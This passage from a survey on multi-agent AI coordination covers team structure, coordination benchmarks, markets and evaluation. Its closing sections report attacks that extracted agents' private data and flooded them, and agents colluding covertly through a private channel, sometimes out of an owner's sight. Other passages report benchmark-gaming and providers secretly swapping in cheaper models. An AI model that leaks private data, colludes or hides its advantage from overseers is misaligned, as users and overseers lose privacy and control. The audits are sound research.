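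Each of these is a single case, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as general rules. They imply that a team of critics needs some way to protect a well-supported minority view, while a sequence needs a stage with the authority to send work back. Just adding a lead might provide neither, since a lead can also side with the majority or accept an empty report.

### The thousand-agent proof

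Martin gives the most detailed account of a large team from 2026, the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. They had a lead, but they did much of their coordinating through ordinary software that any agent could use.

The engineers chose a database for sharing out tasks partly because it handles simultaneous writes safely, which a plain text file does not. If two of the 999 helpers try to claim the same lemma at once, the database can assign it to one and reject the other's claim without the lead needing to know. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and asked to merge finished proofs into the main branch, where a grader checked them. The only help the lead received during the run was 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with encouragement to keep going.

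Earlier attempts had two problems. During work on the first proof, published in September, agents lost track of the project until the team moved to Prove2Me. That platform also kept each statement in a separate file that compiled independently, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same text. The second problem was that all the agents shared one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine removed that limit.

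| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher, with Prove2Me | A lead agent, with a general-purpose database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length | 13 million lines | About one seventh of that |

We can't credit the lead with the whole difference, because the November agents also ran on a stronger model, started with lemmas from the September proof, and were far more numerous. The account does show that the work no longer needed a researcher to direct it or a specialised platform. But nobody has reported a run with the same model, database and grader and no lead, so we don't know how much of the lead's job the database could have done.

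### Choosing a structure

The evidence points to a few features of a task that an owner can check in advance.

| Feature of the task | Structure it favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One agent already succeeds about half the time or more | Single agent | Kim and colleagues |
| Every part depends on unrecorded decisions in the others | Single agent, or one agent that makes all the changes | Stanford HAI; Yan |
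| The work divides into parts whose boundaries somebody can state at the start | Coordinator with workers | VentureBeat; Martin |
| Nobody knows where the solution lies, but a program can score every attempt | Peers with shared notes | Park and colleagues |
| Progress is hard to measure, or compute is scarce | Single agent, or independent attempts | Park and colleagues |
| Agents are very lightly or very heavily loaded | Peers with simple rules | Lesser and Corkill |

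A task can have several of these features. The Fermat proof had clear parts and a program that checked every attempt, and its team used both a lead and a shared record. The table is also weakest on the choice between a coordinator and peers for a task that clearly requires a team, which is where an owner most needs guidance. Most of the experiments compare teams with single agents, or communicating agents with ones that don't communicate.

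The answer probably depends on how strong the model is. A stronger model succeeds more often alone, which moves familiar tasks above the threshold and makes teams unnecessary for them. But it also makes harder tasks worth attempting, and a single agent may again succeed only rarely on those, so the owner may still need a team for them.

The threshold may also change as models improve. In the arithmetic above, the team spoiled 20% of the tasks that a single agent would have completed, and the break-even point was 60%. If a stronger model helped the agents work together better, so that they spoiled only 10%, the break-even point would rise to 75%. Kim and colleagues measured the threshold for the models they had, so an owner who adopts a much stronger model should measure it again.

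Stronger models could also make the lead less important, if helpers learn to find the next useful task in a shared record without instructions. Or they could make it more valuable, because a better lead divides the work better. An owner with a grader and a shared database could find out by running the same team on the same task with and without a lead.

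## Can agents with different owners coordinate without a central authority?

The firm in the previous section could run its team with and without a lead because it owned every agent. When Ana's and Ben's assistants have different owners, nobody can appoint a lead or rewrite both sets of instructions. Three separate problems can then arise. If 9:00 and 11:00 suit both people equally well, the assistants only need a convention for picking the same slot. If Ana prefers 11:00 and Ben prefers 9:00, their interests conflict. If Ben gives way today because Ana's assistant has offered to give way next month, he is relying on a promise that may not be kept. An arrangement that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

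### Left or right

Suppose several companies train self-driving cars separately. Two cars that meet on a narrow road score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Each company trains its cars together, and they settle on one side by chance, with left and right equally likely. In self-play, where cars from the same company meet, they always score 1. In cross-play, where cars from different companies meet, their habits match with probability 1/2, so the average score is 1/2. The companies could not detect this problem from their self-play scores.

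Ad hoc teamwork is one of two lines of research that address the problem. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. An ad hoc teammate usually learns about its partners while working with them. For example, two cars that meet repeatedly could each pick a side at random until their choices match, then keep those choices. On average, they would first match at their second meeting. This is acceptable if a mismatch means stopping and reversing, but not if it means a crash.

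In zero-shot coordination, agents must coordinate with new partners without time to learn how they behave. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what learning rule independent designers should agree on if they can't agree on strategies. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the other is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play learn to pull a 1-point lever, but strangers can't tell those nine apart, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Both would do better to pull the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one with that value.

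Their method, Other-Play, finds this answer by shuffling the labels during training. It looks for the strategy π that maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where J is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. An agent can't learn "pull the third lever" if its partner's third lever keeps moving.

Other-Play can't help the cars choose the same side, because left and right are exactly alike and neither stands out as the odd lever does. That choice requires something from outside the game, such as a law or an existing habit. Other-Play also requires designers to identify the game's symmetries and agree to use the method. That agreement is itself a convention, though it replaces many smaller ones.

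### Hanabi

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited number of hints to tell one another about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Experienced teams read more into a hint than its literal content, so "this card is red" may mean "play it now" in one team and "keep it" in another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that a strategy that scores well in self-play is of little use if it works only when teammates follow it exactly.

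*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret each hint as if the partner had been acting at random, which stops private codes from developing. Its simplest version scored lower with training partners, at 20.52, but almost the same with agents from other runs, at 20.41.

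In the most recent study, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write Hanabi strategies as computer programs and compared these with trained neural networks. The last column of the table gives scores when playing with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions human players use and scores 21.05 with a copy of itself.

| Two-player method | Self-play | Cross-play between separate runs | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
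|---|---|---|---|
| Network, standard self-play training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Network, training with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Network, Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program, with written conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

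Cross-play between separate runs of one method, the usual measure, is only a weak test of whether agents can coordinate with strangers. By that measure, the networks in the second and third rows have practically solved the game, yet both average only about 4 or 5 with the Will-Hanabi bot. With bots trained on records of human games, the Off-Belief Learning network averaged 19.70, while the one trained with extra randomness averaged 11.64.

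Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, ran a slightly stronger test with 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in coding details, as if separate programmers had written them. They kept the 11 that played competently. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This is reassuring for programmers who have agreed on a method, but it is little evidence about programmers who haven't.

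The coding agents had two hours to write a program, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. Chirra and colleagues told them to aim for a high score with unknown partners, but gave them only self-play results. The approach also worked in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which some kitchens require partners to agree on a signal while they play. In one of those kitchens, networks trained by self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others, while Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with their own partners and 172 with others. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 did best.

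The models' training data may have included these games. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens in the benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its programs still beat every earlier method. They also did well in two new kitchens. Shared training probably still helps the models agree, much as a shared education helps people. Chirra and colleagues don't claim to have separated the two effects.

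The fifth row of the table matters most for open systems because it shows that a public document was enough for coordination on this kind of problem. Fable 5.1's score with the bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25 after the model read a description of the conventions. It had never encountered the bot before, and nobody enforces the conventions.

### A signal that both sides find natural

Reasoning about the partner is less reliable when there is only one chance. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without penalty, or take a penalty of 5 to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. If strangers are equally likely to take the light to mean cat or dog, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing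 the wall guarantees a net 5.

Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code was arbitrary but still used one, in which turning the light on meant a cat. GPT-5.2 independently decided that the light naturally meant a dog. Telling models that they were playing with a copy of themselves worsened coordination, because they became more confident that they shared a code when they did not.

Hayler and colleagues then added a short principle to both agents' instructions, telling them to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agents now consistently removed the wall. In nine small games, the principle reduced failures in six for one model and in five for another. But in games where the agents could have formed a convention during play, the principle made them too cautious to try.

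Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to newer models and to letting agents test and revise their programs. But Hayler and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Designers of a system where even the first mistake would be serious would do better to publish the code than to rely on each agent's sense of what is natural.

### Two roads

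A shared convention doesn't remove a conflict of interest. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Drivers choose between a highway, which always takes one hour, and a bridge, which takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it. The bridge never takes longer than the highway, so each driver who cares only about time takes the bridge. Then x = 1, and everyone spends an hour.

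If a share x took the bridge and the rest took the highway, the average time would be

C(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1.

The total cost is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. At that split, half the drivers would save 30 minutes and the rest would lose nothing, but no individual driver has a reason to move to the highway. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, which here is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3.

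Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that 4/3 is the worst ratio for any road network in which travel times rise linearly with traffic. The ratio can be much higher if travel times rise faster than linearly. If the bridge took x¹⁰ hours, the average travel time would still be 1 hour at equilibrium but about 0.28 hours at the optimum, a ratio of about 3.5.

A toll worth half an hour on the bridge would produce the best division of drivers between the roads, but someone would have to own the tollbooth. Every driver would then give up the equivalent of an hour in time and money combined, so drivers would gain only if they got the revenue back. Sharing it equally among a large number of drivers would hardly affect anyone's choice of road, unlike refunds of the Clarke tax in Ana and Ben's case.

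The calculation also assumes that drivers' utilities are known. Suppose an hour is worth $40 to half the drivers and $10 to the other half. With everyone on the bridge, the average cost is $25. Sending a random half to the highway lowers it to $18.75, while sending the $10 drivers lowers it to $15, so the price of anarchy is now 5/3. If an authority asked drivers how urgent their trips were, they would all say urgent. Any bridge toll between $5 and $20 would move the $10 drivers to the highway without asking, but whoever sets the toll has to know roughly how much drivers value their time.

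### Competing for a limited resource

The price of anarchy describes agents that have reached an equilibrium, and language-model agents may do better or worse than they would at equilibrium. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With four agents and a capacity of two, the system overloads when three or more agents request a unit. An agent gains a point if it requests when there is room or stays out when there is an overload, and otherwise loses a point.

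If every agent tossed a fair coin, the system would overload in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can behave "dumber" as a group.

But the coin toss is a demanding standard, because self-interested agents would not stick to it. Against three agents that toss coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting and only one time in eight by staying out. If all four agents request with the same probability and none can gain by changing its own, that probability is about 65%, and the system overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this selfish equilibrium, so the scoring rule could account for their whole shortfall against the coin toss, but the larger models did worse than the equilibrium.

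Even that result is uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. The 72.5% also seems inconsistent with their own breakdown of the agents. At that rate, the average agent would have to take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds, but the breakdown places 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent, large-model runs in a group that averaged 21%.

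The instructions had a clearer effect. In groups of three with a capacity of one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, while agents told to be cautious did so in 25%, about the same rate as a random policy. In an open system, each owner writes these instructions separately and has a reason to make them optimistic.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents running on very small models. When the capacity was below about half the number of agents, independent coin tosses caused the fewest overloads. Above that level, groups of varied models that adapted to results did better. But Johnson built the capacity into the coin-tossing policy and hid it from the adaptive agents. The models also predicted the next number in a list of past demands rather than reasoning about the game, and other software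 turned the prediction into a decision, so the experiment is weak evidence about current assistants.

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) examined how much a better model helps an agent once its competitors have it too. In each round, 11 agents chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won a point while the others lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

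| Agents on the stronger model | Its advantage in points per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

Six agents that follow the same reasoning form a majority whichever side they choose. Chong and colleagues also predicted where the advantage should disappear. Suppose the weaker agents lean towards one side with probability 1/2 + ε, and the stronger ones pick the opposite side with probability q. The two pulls cancel when the stronger model's share of the population is

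f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

The formula gives 0.14 with their estimates of 0.039 for ε and 0.737 for q, and they measured 0.13. The agreement may be partly luck, since they ran each combination only one to three times and the prediction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

Eleven agents that each chose by tossing a fair coin would lose about 0.25 points per agent per round. A group using only the weaker model lost 0.26, and a group using only the stronger model lost 0.40. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium in this game because neither option is better when everyone else chooses at random. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to make choosing at random easier, but the agents mostly didn't act on it. An owner could instead have ordinary software make the random choice.

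That would not be enough in Mori and Johnson's game, because an owner whose agent tosses a fair coin does worse than one whose agent always requests. Owners who want fewer overloads therefore have to promise one another that their agents will keep tossing.

### Promises among strangers

The postmen in the earlier example could rely on each other because the theory assumed that each could check whether the other had delivered the letters. Suppose instead that a travel assistant pays a hotel's agent for a quiet room in March. The hotel earns $20 if it keeps its word and $50 if it sells the quiet room to someone else and gives the traveller a noisy one. Cheating earns it $30 more, so it has a financial reason to keep its word only if something else offsets that gain.

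If each broken promise lost the hotel two future bookings, worth $40 in total, it would keep its word. This works only if future customers can recognise the hotel and hear about what it did. If the hotel can register under a new name for $5, cheating costs it only $5. A deposit works without future business, but somebody has to hold it and judge complaints. If the judge catches half of all cheating, the deposit must be at least $60.

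| What strangers need | What it provides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A link between the agent that promised and someone who can bear the consequences | A cost of starting again under another name |
| Records | Evidence of what the agents agreed and did | Logs that neither side can alter alone |
| Reputation | A loss of future business after a broken promise | Truthful reports that reach later partners |
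| Escrow | Money that a third party holds until the work is done | A way to tell whether it was done |
| Liability | Compensation when the other safeguards fail | A court, and a person or company that answers for the agent |

Software can supply much of the first two. Someone outside the bargain has to judge whether the room was quiet.

With language-model agents, a customer can know who provides an agent without knowing which model it runs. In *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied providers that charge for a strong model and secretly supply a cheaper one. They call this free riding, though economists usually use the term for people who enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. They tested seven frameworks for agent teams on tasks in programming, mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. In each test, they replaced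 GPT-4o in one role with one of three Llama models, and they repeated the test three times.

Giving one agent a weaker model reduced performance by as much as 80%, depending on the agent's role. In programming tasks, giving the weaker model to the agent that wrote the code reduced performance by 20%, 78% and 79% in three of the frameworks, while giving it to any other agent in them made no difference. A customer who can check only one supplier should therefore check the one whose agent does the central work.

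In the more fragile frameworks, the weakest Llama model cut performance by more than 60%, but the strongest usually cut it by less than 10%. Cheating that causes the smaller drop is the greater worry because it is harder to notice. A customer who expects 90% of tasks to succeed would have to check about 130 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 82%. The models are now old, but that calculation doesn't depend on them. A central server managed every team in the experiment, so customers could compare suppliers from one place. Agents that hire one another directly would have to pool their records before they could make the same comparison.

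### From KQML to Agent2Agent

Several standards let agents from different makers exchange messages. The older ones, from the 1990s, are KQML, which grew out of an American research programme on knowledge sharing, and the language of FIPA, a standards body for agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025.

| Standard | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
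|---|---|---|
| KQML | Message types such as "ask" and "tell", with labels for the sender, the receiver and the language of the content | What the content means, and whether it is true |
| FIPA | Message types with formal definitions, directories of agents, and set exchanges such as the Contract Net | How to check that a sender meets the definitions |
| MCP | How an agent finds out what a tool does and what input it needs, and how it calls the tool | Whether the tool's description is accurate |
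| A2A | How an agent advertises its skills, accepts a task, reports progress and returns a result | Whether it has those skills, what it wants, and what it owes if it fails |

FIPA tried to standardise the most. Under its definition, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it. This worked in theory for agents whose beliefs a programmer had written down, but the receiver couldn't inspect those beliefs, so it couldn't tell a lie from an honest message. FIPA also had message types for accepting a proposal and agreeing to act. MCP and A2A in their basic form describe calls and tasks, so agents have to express promises in ordinary language.

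Newer standards are beginning to cover promises. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which more than 60 organisations helped to develop. The protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for payments that agents initiate. A signed mandate can help settle whether Ana authorised her assistant to spend $300 on a room, but not whether the room was quiet.

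### A market with a server in the middle

Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market to see how agents with different owners trade. In the larger version, 100 assistants act for customers and 300 service agents act for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the usual price of the items to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. The customer's utility is that value minus the price paid. Because the researchers wrote the utility functions themselves, they could add up the utilities of all customers.

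When the market gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. With an ordinary keyword search, totals were lower, but still generally higher than from choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking for outdoor seating. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the total fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

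The assistants also accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. If this carries over to real markets, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from better food or lower prices. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost value to the assistants' mistakes, not to conflicts between agents and their owners. Their design also limited the problem of promises. No one directed the agents, but a central server registered them, ran the search, carried their messages and handled every payment. The experiment shows that agents with different owners can trade fairly well when a central server provides these services.

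### Is a shared protocol a central authority?

A protocol's authors are a central body in one of the senses defined in the first section, since they set rules for agents they didn't build. Their power depends on what happens to an agent that breaks the rules. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a crash, and an agent that ignores A2A's message format won't be understood. Once most agents follow such a rule, each has its own reason to keep following it, and nobody has to enforce it. The Hanabi conventions work the same way.

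Drivers gain by dodging a toll, and a hotel gains by reselling a quiet room. Rules against these things need someone who can penalize violations, and writing the rules into a protocol doesn't provide that enforcer. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists four things that open agent systems need for security: standard protocols, registration and discovery, vetting of resources, and governance. A protocol can exist as a document, but somebody has to operate the other three. An operator that can refuse to list an agent has power over the agent's owner, even if it never tells the agent what to do.

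There could be many such operators. Human commerce has competing banks, marketplaces and courts, and none of them directs all trade. But if each operator keeps its own records, a hotel with a bad reputation in one marketplace can start over in another. Sharing records would prevent that, but a false complaint would then damage an honest hotel's reputation in every marketplace. The operators would also need to agree on who can correct it.

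## Do results from test domains hold in deployment?

A marketplace operator might vet agents by putting each through a few hundred simulated bookings and listing those that do well. How much this protects customers depends on what the simulation leaves out. In Hanabi, for example, test scores were misleading because networks that played almost perfectly among themselves did badly with an unfamiliar bot.

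### What the classical domains held fixed

| Domain | What researchers usually held fixed | What it was good for |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit game | Four predators, one prey, a grid, a prey that moves at random | Comparing ways to coordinate, with and without messages |
| Vehicle monitoring testbed | Cooperative nodes with a common goal | Studying lost messages and failed nodes |
| Robot soccer | Two teams, the rules, an agreed score | Fast decisions under noise, and direct contests between designs |
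| Trading Agent Competition | The goods, the auction rules, the scoring | Bidding against programs that other groups wrote |
| StarCraft micromanagement | The armies and starting positions on each map, and the enemy's program | Training agents together that must act apart |

In the pursuit game, which dates from 1986, the predators win by surrounding the prey so that it can't move. Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, list what a researcher must decide before the game can be played, including what counts as capture, the size and shape of the board, the legal moves, what the predators can see and how the prey behaves.

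A test domain's settings can determine whether a strategy works. In 1992 Richard Korf gave each predator in the pursuit game a simple rule, to move toward the prey and away from the other predators. The predators closed in from different sides without exchanging messages, and they did especially well on boards with diagonal moves or hexagonal spaces. Korf concluded that explicit cooperation is rarely necessary, at least in the pursuit game and perhaps more broadly. His results were sound for the boards he tried, but Haynes and Sen later found versions of the game in which his rules don't work.

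Stone and Veloso regarded the pursuit domain as a toy and recommended robot soccer as a more realistic test. Players in the soccer simulator have limited vision, noisy sensors and limited stamina. They share one narrow communication channel, and opponents may understand their messages. Twenty-nine teams entered the simulator's first competition in 1997, so designers had to prepare for opponents they had not written. For teams with physical robots, the lighting at a competition never matched the lighting in the laboratory, so some built vision systems that recalibrated themselves.

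In the Trading Agent Competition, programs assembled trips for imaginary clients by bidding for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in many auctions at once. Stone pointed out that even Shoham and colleagues thought equilibrium was a less useful guide there, because no player could be expected to consider every possible strategy.

### The case for small domains

An experimenter can reset a simulator and run the same case again, which matters most for rare failures. If an assistant double-books its user once in 1,000 meetings, a tester needs about 3,000 meetings for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A simulator can produce those overnight without disrupting anyone's real appointments.

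In a small enough domain, the experimenter can also compute the best possible result, as Zou and colleagues did for their scheduling agents. In a real office, a disappointing schedule might mean that the assistant did poorly or that no good schedule existed that week.

Small domains also make it easier to find causes. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one algorithm on three simple games that differed in what each agent could see. When a listener learned about its goal only through a narrow message channel, the speaker's past behaviour explained more than 15% of the uncertainty about the listener's next action, a larger share than in the other two games. Where each agent received rich information about its goal at every step, past behaviour mattered little. Since the algorithm was the same, the difference came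 from the games.

All these advantages come from control over the domain. But a designer who controls everything may remove the difficulty the domain was supposed to contain.

### Winning battles without looking

This happened with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which for several years was perhaps the most popular test of centralised training with decentralised execution. Its 14 scenarios are all StarCraft II battles against enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI. QMIX earned much of its reputation in battles of this kind.

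Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that could see nothing of the battle. Each agent received only its own identity and the number of steps since the start, so it could learn only which action to take at each step. On several maps, these blind agents won as often as agents with normal vision, and on others they did worse but still won often. Across two training methods, at least one blind team learned a good strategy on all but four maps.

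A timetable of actions can work in SMAC because every battle on a given map started with the same units in the same places. If the start is fixed and nothing happens by chance, some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any strategy. Similarly, if every test gave Ana and Ben the same two calendars, an assistant that always wrote 14:00 would get full marks without opening either calendar.

Ellis and colleagues then checked how much the observations mattered to a trained QMIX team. They hid every feature of the battle and tried to predict the value that QMIX gave to the team's situation. For most of a battle, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average value. So researchers can still use the StarCraft results to rank training methods on those maps, but the results are weak evidence that the agents had learned to act on partial information.

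The replacement, SMACv2, randomizes the units and starting positions in each battle and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges. Blind agents could not learn a good strategy on any of its maps. Ellis and colleagues also proposed a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it afterwards. The team must then find a way to share what that unit sees, and the methods tested struggled to achieve even modest results.

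*Two-Bridge* (2026) describes the original SMAC as nearly saturated, with many algorithms winning almost every battle on most maps. *HLSMAC* (2025) describes another successor, SMAC-Hard, which varies the enemy's strategy because algorithms had learned to exploit the weaknesses of one fixed opponent. Researchers still use the original, usually alongside a newer test, as *Escaping Local Views* (2026) does.

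The wider problem has continued since SMAC. Tessera and colleagues checked whether agents in 37 cooperative scenarios needed the abilities the scenarios were meant to test. They compared agents with and without memory, and examined whether one agent's private information helped predict another's actions.

| Test suite | Scenarios | Memory improved the score | Private information helped predict a teammate's actions |
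|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Particle Environments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style, SMACv2 maps | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robot bodies with several controllers) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37. Five of the others are the original Overcooked kitchens, where agents see everything and have little to remember, so 16 of 32 is a fairer figure. The jump from one kitchen in five to nine in eleven suggests that the redesign in Overcooked V2 made private information matter. Tessera and colleagues found no such change between the old and new StarCraft maps, but three new maps are too few to be conclusive. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes SMACv2 as a significant improvement.

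The audit's results depend on the agents as well as the domains. Tessera and colleagues used two standard training methods, and neither made good use of memory in Hanabi. A better method might have, so a zero in the table does not prove that a domain is easy.

### Unfamiliar partners

Random starting positions don't help if the agents always play with the partners they trained with. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, varies the partners instead. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe the procedure:

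1. A developer trains a group of agents in a game for as long as it likes. In one of the games, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river.
2. The testers separately train other agents, the background population, and keep them away from the developer.
3. The testers mix the two groups. In "resident" mode the developer's agents are the majority, and in "visitor" mode they are the minority. No agent can learn during the test.
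4. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents alone. With m such agents, it is (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], where the sum covers only those m agents.

Using trained agents as partners makes new tests easy to create, because each new group of partners turns an existing game into a new test. The first release had more than 80 tests with two to sixteen players. Agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. A plausible reason is that the group-reward agents had never trained with agents that exploited them.

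Melting Pot lets agents practise in the game they will be tested on, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains is meant to isolate the effect of unfamiliar partners. Because the partners were unfamiliar but the games were fixed, entrants in a later contest had more reason to tailor their agents to the games. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed the entries of 23 teams on 51 tests that the organisers had held back. The top entries were more likely to do well on tests that required no cooperative ability, and the winner had reportedly written fixed rules for particular games.

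### Mixed motives in ordinary language

The 2024 Concordia contest varied both the setting and the partners, and the agents communicated in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams whose agents haggled over fruit, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and chose a pub with friends who had different favourites. Another language model acted as game master and decided what happened after each move.

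Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as code to store memories or do calculations. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked them on 14 unseen ones, some of which included partners who offered no real chance to cooperate.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

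These figures describe a small model from 2024, so they don't show what current agents can do. A more lasting result is that several participants scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting to the practice scenarios might explain the poor results better than any limit on the model's ability to cooperate.

### Auditing leaks and collusion

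Terrarium and Colosseum, two platforms from overlapping teams, test what happens when some agents are dishonest or under attack. Both present a task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the decisions x, such as the slot for a meeting, and the team's score is a sum of smaller scores:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x).

For Ana and Ben, F would be the last column of their table. The designers chose this format because they can compute the best possible total and measure how much an attack lowers the total.

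Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Terrarium*, had ten agents schedule meetings, eight manage household appliances and six choose outfits in matching colours. With GPT-4.1 mini, the scheduling agents reached 81.8% of the range between the worst and best schedules. The researchers then attacked them:

| Attack on the scheduling agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking an agent for another's private information | Correct answers every time, despite an instruction to keep it private |
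| Flooding agents with text until they fail | Succeeded in all 30 runs |
| One dishonest agent | Score of 81.7% |
| Three rounds of false messages | Score of 79.1% |

The paper concludes that one dishonest agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but a fall of 0.1 points is far smaller than the variation between runs. The results on privacy and flooding are much stronger. The averages also leave out runs in which an agent failed to make all its decisions. Such failures were common in the smallest model's runs, which may explain why it had the best average for household appliances.

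Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied collusion in 19 models. They gave two agents in a team a private channel and did not tell them to misuse it. They measured each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own decision:

δᵢ = (best reward available to i, given the others' decisions) − (reward that i received).

The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own. With the private channel, this advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15.

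If the channel had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more rises would still occur about one time in three, so 11 rises alone are weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. Fifteen or more would occur about one time in a hundred. Nakamura and colleagues also concede that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of an extra channel to talk on.

Some pairs of agents used their messages to plan collusion but then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, so an auditor has to check both messages and actions. In a simulated hospital, a coalition that included the agent in charge of supplies could favour itself while the hospital's total score stayed normal, so an owner who watched only the total would not have noticed.

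| Test | What it varies | What somebody still assigns |
|---|---|---|
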